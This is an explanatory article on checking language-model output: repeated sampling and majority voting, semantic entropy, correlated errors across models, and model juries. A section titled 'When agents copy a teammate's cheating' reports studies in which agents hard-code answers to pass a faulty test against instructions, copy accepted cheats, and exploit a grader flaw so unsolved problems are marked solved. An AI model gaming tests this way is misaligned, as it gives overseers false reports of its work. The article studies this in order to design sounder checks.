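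The number of training steps is an imperfect substitute for the amount of data, because later steps start from a model that earlier steps have already changed, and developers usually vary the size of the updates during a run. A developer can test the effect of the amount directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the model on, for example, 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 bad examples, keeping the total number of examples fixed and using several random seeds for each amount.

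Even then, a sudden onset in the results could come from the way testers count misbehaviour. In this invented case, every 100 bad examples raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount, and the tester reads 50 answers from each copy:

| Bad examples | Log-odds of a harmful answer | Share of harmful answers | Chance that 50 answers include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 88% |
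| 100 | −4 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 200 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 50% | Practically 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 88% | Practically 0 |

The tester could easily find nothing at 100 examples and conclude that misbehaviour starts somewhere between 100 and 200, even though the log-odds of misbehaviour had risen at a constant rate from the first example. Reading 500 answers per copy would almost certainly reveal the misbehaviour at 100 examples. A developer who can see the model's probabilities would need far fewer samples to detect the rise by comparing the probabilities of a fixed harmful answer and a fixed harmless one.

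## Repeating a task and taking a vote

A model that answers a question correctly on one run may fail on the next, and testers often can't predict which will happen. One way to handle this is to run the task several times and compare the results. The runs will differ at any temperature above zero. Repetition needs no second model or further training, but it multiplies the compute required and helps only with errors that change from run to run.

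### Self-consistency

The standard method, self-consistency, comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning on the same problem many times, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. The idea is that a problem has many valid routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

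Voting over 40 samples per problem raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but required generating roughly 40 times as much text. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to its own text, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%). The method requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't work directly on essays or conversations.

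### What a vote does to one question

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number n of samples, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. For five samples with p = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. With p = 0.4, the same sum gives 32%.

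| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes a model more consistent, whether it is usually right or usually wrong. It can also turn a small improvement between model sizes into a large one. If a larger model raises the chance that a single answer is correct from 45% to 55%, the chance that a majority vote of 101 answers is correct rises from 16% to 84%. Anyone comparing model sizes should therefore check whether the scores come from single answers or votes.

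When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even with less than half the votes. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong ones come up 10% each, a large vote will nearly always be right. This helps explain how voting raised an early GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 14.6% to 23.4%, although most of its individual answers were wrong.

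A vote of five can stop once three answers match. With two possible answers and p = 0.6, stopping early cuts the average number of calls from 5 to about 4.1, and with p = 0.97 to about 3.1. The saving is harder to measure for reasoning models because most of their output is the reasoning they write before answering, and its length varies. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested an early-stopping rule on two such models, with up to 32 calls per problem. The share of tokens saved was over 3 percentage points lower than the share of calls saved, so a budget should be set in tokens.

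### When more calls lower the score

Most tests mix questions that voting helps with questions that it harms. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if an unlimited number of votes would get it right, and hard if they would get it wrong. Suppose that 60% of the questions on a test are easy, with p₁ = 0.85, and the rest are hard, with p₂ = 0.4. Each question has two possible answers:

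| Calls per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 25% | 70% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 61% |

The score peaks at five calls. With 25, it is slightly lower than with one, at 25 times the price.

Going from n calls to n + 2 changes the accuracy on a question in proportion to

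(p(1 − p))^((n+1)/2) · (2p − 1).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.13 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. If α is the share of easy questions, gains and losses balance at

n* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))],

which is 5.2 here. With these values of p₁ and p₂, the score rises and then falls only if more than about 35% of the questions are easy. With fewer, voting hurts from the start. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but its formula for the best number of calls is correct.)

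Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on AVERITEC, a fact-checking test, as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote was bound to choose the wrong one. Finding the best number of calls for a real task requires a sample of questions with known answers.

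Voting only on the easy questions would be better, but the samples don't reliably show which those are. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions for a small Qwen model, and on 65.7% for a Llama model. These percentages count questions regardless of how much accuracy fell, and a question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight would have beaten single answers by 14 to 17 points. Rules based on how far the samples agreed came within 0.2 points of an ordinary 64-sample vote, so they captured almost none of that gain.

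### Ten thousand samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 repeatedly on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. With 100 samples per problem, the model solved 82.9% of them at least once. With 10,000, it solved 98.44%, or all but two. This share is the average pass@k, which the paper calls coverage.

They also tried to pick the right answer from the samples, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking 100 times as many samples added less than one point because a vote stops improving once it has found the model's most common answer.

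Coverage keeps rising because problems differ widely in difficulty. On any one problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows that the average over a benchmark can improve much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough problems have a tiny success rate. For example, if four problems have success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, each tenfold increase in attempts makes roughly one more of them likely to be solved.

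Rare successes are useful when a program can identify them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Running a cheap model several times can also cost less than running an expensive one once. Brown and colleagues compared the models at 2024 prices. With five attempts at each fault, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80. With one attempt at each, GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

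When no such test is available, a model can read all the attempts and then decide on an answer. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports that this method consistently beat majority voting, and that it often recovered the right answer when fewer than half of 16 attempts were correct. It requires one more round of reasoning over a long prompt.

### Voting with reasoning models

Voting still helps reasoning models on hard problems, but it uses many more tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 512-sample vote raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 68% to 82%. The vote used 100 million extra tokens. The competition has 30 problems, so that is about 24 million tokens for each additional problem solved. Voting raised the score of the stronger GPT-OSS-120B from 91.8% to 97.0%.

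Voting can correct few errors when a model is nearly always right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question from 2025 models on the American law school admission test. On 1,037 practice questions, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls such gains negligible and describes the errors of frontier models as deterministic. But voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors and introduced none, so most of those errors varied between samples. Each correction took about 230 extra calls.

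Reasoning also changes the errors themselves. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters were identical. For each problem he calculated the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from eight samples, were the same:

collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them gave answer a. Six wrong answers split 4, 1 and 1 have a collision rate of 12/30, or 40%.

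On 500 MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average collision rate of 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. It also rose in all nine comparisons where Althoubi could restrict the test to problems that both modes got wrong repeatedly, so the difference isn't only because the problems that reasoning still gets wrong are harder. Shared errors make voting less useful, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. On the MATH problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

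Althoubi tested giving confident answers more weight in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. Fu and colleagues similarly found that weighting by average confidence changed scores by at most 0.4 points. Their improvements came from discarding most of the answers. Keeping only the 10% of answers that ended most confidently raised GPT-OSS-120B's score to 99.9% on AIME, but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on another competition. A safer use of confidence is to stop unpromising attempts early, which saved up to 84.7% of the tokens in their tests.

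### Voting at every step

Voting on the final answer doesn't work for very long tasks, because even a small error rate per step means that almost no run is fully correct. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) voted on each step instead. Their system, MAKER, makes a new model call for each step and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes.

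Suppose that a sample gives the right move with probability p and one particular wrong move with probability 1 − p. In any series of votes that the right move wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote turns this into a series that the wrong move wins, and multiplies its probability by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chances of a wrong and a right result are therefore in that ratio, which gives

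P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A task of s steps needs all of them right:

P(task right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For a million steps at 99% accuracy per sample:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
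| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 takes a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. If accuracy per sample falls to 90%, a 98% chance of a perfect run requires k = 8 and about ten calls per step.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, and accepted a move once it led by three votes (k = 3). Every accepted move was correct, and the run took more than 3.1 million calls. A lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, which puts the chance of a perfect run at about 99.9%.

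The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed at around 8 disks. MAKER avoids two of their difficulties, because each call includes the current position and the previous move but not the earlier ones, and voting corrects mistakes before they affect later moves. But the prompt also contained the method for solving the puzzle, so the result shows that a model can reliably carry out a known procedure, but not whether it could have divided up an unfamiliar task.

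The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In a trial on 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1-mini never made an error on the same step in two separate runs. The full run fit these assumptions less well, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent.

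A single bad step can ruin a task. If the model picks a wrong move 60% of the time, a vote with k = 3 gets that step right only 23% of the time, and k = 4 lowers this to 16%. *LEAD* (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters swap places along a row. Most steps were simple, but on a few hard ones the model kept making the same mistake, so more votes didn't help. Testers should look for the worst steps before a long run, since average accuracy can hide them.

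### Disagreement as a warning

Samples can also show when not to trust an answer. In *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that works on whole sentences. It samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, which another model judges by whether each answer implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group. Semantic entropy is then

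H = −Σ P(g) ln P(g),

where P(g) is the share of answers in group g, or the total probability the model gives them if that is available. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a split of 5, 3 and 2 gives 1.03, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%. The grouping can cause false alarms. When some answers gave a full date and others only the year, semantic entropy was high although all of them were right. An application could refuse to answer when entropy is high, or pass the question to a person. The check requires ten generations per question plus the comparisons, so it suits questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

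Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero, as it is when the model is always right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Tan, Sun and colleagues measured it in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. On science questions answered by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, semantic entropy ranked a varying error above a right answer 88% of the time. For repeated errors the figure was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so a larger share of their errors is hard to catch this way.

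Strong agreement can therefore mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs of 50 samples per question on graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on only 62% of the cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The 53 people who collected the data wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. However, in a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

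Some errors repeat across samples because all the samples share the same prompt. A model that prefers option B, or misreads a particular format, will do so in nearly every sample. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between samples can expose such errors without requiring more samples. If the model has learned something false, it will probably repeat it under any wording, so finding the error requires evidence from outside the model.

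## Cross-checking with other models and outside tests

A second model can catch an error that the first repeats in every sample, unless both make the same mistake. Software engineers relied on the same idea long before language models, and an experiment in the 1980s showed how far it falls short.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system takes the majority output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

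In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

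If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independence gives

P(no version fails) = Π(1 − pᵢ),

P(exactly one fails) = Σ pᵢ · Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − pⱼ),

and two or more fail in the remaining cases. For these programs that comes to 127 inputs in the million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

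About half of the faults involved more than one program, often from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't blame the specification.

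Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on 702 inputs. The published counts imply that in an average group of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37. That is 19 times fewer, but if the programs had failed independently, the number would have been about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

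Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The main shared fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

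Ron and colleagues call their result strong evidence for the method, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed, and the rest averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures unless two members of a group shared a fault, in which case it removed almost none of the failures from that fault.

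### How many votes a panel is worth

Score each model 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right. If all n models have the same error rate and every pair of scores has correlation r, the average score varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models would. This is the effective number of voters. Ten models with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or 1.8.

| Models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
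|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

A panel of models is worth at most 1/r independent votes, however many models it has. At r = 0.5, going from ten models to a hundred adds less than a fifth of a vote.

The formula summarises a panel well, but it doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 questions and every pair shares four misses, as independence predicts, so r = 0. If all three pairs share the same four questions, the majority is wrong on those four. If each pair shares a different four, the majority is wrong on twelve. No vote can recover the four questions in the first case, because all three models miss them, whereas in the second case each question gets a correct answer from at least one model.

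### How alike the errors of language models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On two other datasets, the equivalents were 2.35 and 2.48. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

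Some of these questions are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority hasn't clearly made an error. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result.

Models can also give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined results from two public leaderboards. When two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But agreement was also higher between models from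 the same company and, even after allowing for that, between more accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

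similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. By this measure too, mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for another capable model to catch.

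Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, that happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. With correlated errors, this rises to 4.2% at r = 0.36 and 3.3% at r = 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, when they read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The measured rates of shared acceptance were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and across-family pairs did slightly worse under a second way of reading the activations. A more accurate second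 model usually helps more than one from a different company.

### Mixed panels, juries and debates

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the chance of passing every test for a problem from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so changing the model is a better way to get variety.

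A panel of models can also grade answers that another model has written. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families graded better than one large model on six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. In Kohli's tests, the nine-model panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. These findings are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a large judge picked in advance, whereas Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking all nine against known answers. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best, but with 200 graded examples it is often better to find the best judge and use it alone.

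Juries also have a bias that adding members may not remove. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. In one of Goel's examples, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model approved 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. But when the same questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

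Another option is to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated that choosing perfectly among 15 models would have raised accuracy on a mixed set of questions from 92.3%, the best single model's score, to 96.7%. Four automatic selectors achieved almost none of that gain. One of them, a language model given a description of every candidate, picked the best overall model every time. However, Chen found that, at equal quality, a panel of different models beats repeated samples from one model.

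In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. A debate with five models and three rounds takes 15 calls, with longer prompts each round, while a vote among five models takes five calls. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of having several answers, and found that plain voting accounts for most of the gain. With a small Qwen model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single agent and 76.9% for a vote. A later method, *Hear Both Sides* (2026), builds on that finding and puts the majority answer from the previous round into every debater's prompt. That may help debaters settle on a good answer, but it also gives a shared mistake more weight. On this evidence, a debate should be used only if it beats a vote with the same number of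 calls.

### When agents copy a teammate's cheating

Models that can read one another's work may acquire failures they wouldn't have had alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong value, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

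When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected the team. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat in 172, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. The 34% is hard to interpret because Vaid describes no comparison group, and 33% of team agents had cheated in the first round of an earlier experiment, when the record was still empty. The audit result is better evidence because only the label changed,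 not the code.

Agents may have treated a label of acceptance as permission to cheat. They could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution failed, which would explain why many copied it after a rejection. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that each saw the code of six neighbours. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 network agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often this happens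 in ordinary use.

A panel should collect every member's answer before any member sees another's. Fifteen agents that have all read the same accepted cheat and agree with it provide little more evidence than the first agent did.

### Checks whose errors have other causes

A check is most useful if it goes wrong for different reasons than the model does. Running a program meets this condition because the computer executes the code as written, and it takes less effort than other such checks. Repeated sampling worked on the software faults described in the previous section because running tests could pick out a rare success. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) also runs database queries, rather than asking another model about them, to measure how well unanimous juries of models screen them.

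However, tests miss rare faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which is how the geometric mistake went undetected in the experiment with coding agents. Even the worst program in that experiment, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance of passing.

Agents can also exploit a flawed test. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and 27 minutes later the grader had marked the other 34 as solved. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. Someone should also try to break the grader before the agents start.

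A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid argument even if ten models have judged it valid. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended, and a person who understands the problem still has to read that statement. The equivalent test for a claim about the physical world is a measurement. It costs more and takes longer, but an error that all the models learned from the same text can't change the result.

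The 27 students also made many of the same errors as one another. Still, Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as labels from nine models are worth. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for any habits of judgement that particular people share. Human reviewers should write down their own answers before they see the models' answers, for the same reason that panel members should.

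### Estimating the correlation before relying on a panel

The correlation depends on the task as well as the models, so a figure from someone else's benchmark is only a starting point. A tester can measure it in four steps:

1. Collect questions from the actual task whose answers come from an outside check. In Kohli's data, about 200 were enough for the effective number of voters to settle.
2. Run every model on all of them and record which questions each gets wrong.
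3. For each pair, take the shares p₁ and p₂ that each model gets wrong and the share b that both get wrong, and calculate r = (b − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).
4. Average r over all pairs and put it into the formula for the effective number of voters.

Suppose one model misses 40 of 200 questions, another misses 50, and they share 30 misses. Then p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.25 and b = 0.15. If the misses were independent, b would be 0.05, so r = 0.10/0.173, or 0.58, and the pair is equivalent to 1.27 independent votes. The tester should also compare the panel's vote with its best member on fresh questions, since a panel with a low r can still be less accurate than one good model.

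If nobody knows the answers, contradictions give a partial estimate of how often models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The count is only a lower limit, because models that accept only the false claim don't contradict themselves.

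Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million runs. Confirming a joint rate that low would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

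### What no vote can catch

If every model gets a question wrong, any method that picks one of their answers, including voting, will also get it wrong. The share of such questions limits how accurate a panel can be. Chen ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%, so even perfect selection could have reached only 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would miss just 2.1%. A tester should therefore count the questions that every model misses instead of estimating the number from those correlations.

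Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures, because in a large panel some model will probably pick the right letter by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

Cross-checking is most misleading when models agree on the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of about 12,000 exam questions. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, and a vote among the models can't settle whether they are.

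Disagreement between models shows a user which answers to check, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A user who relies on a panel should therefore check a random sample of its unanimous answers by some outside means. If 100 sampled answers are all right, the error rate among unanimous answers is probably below 3%.
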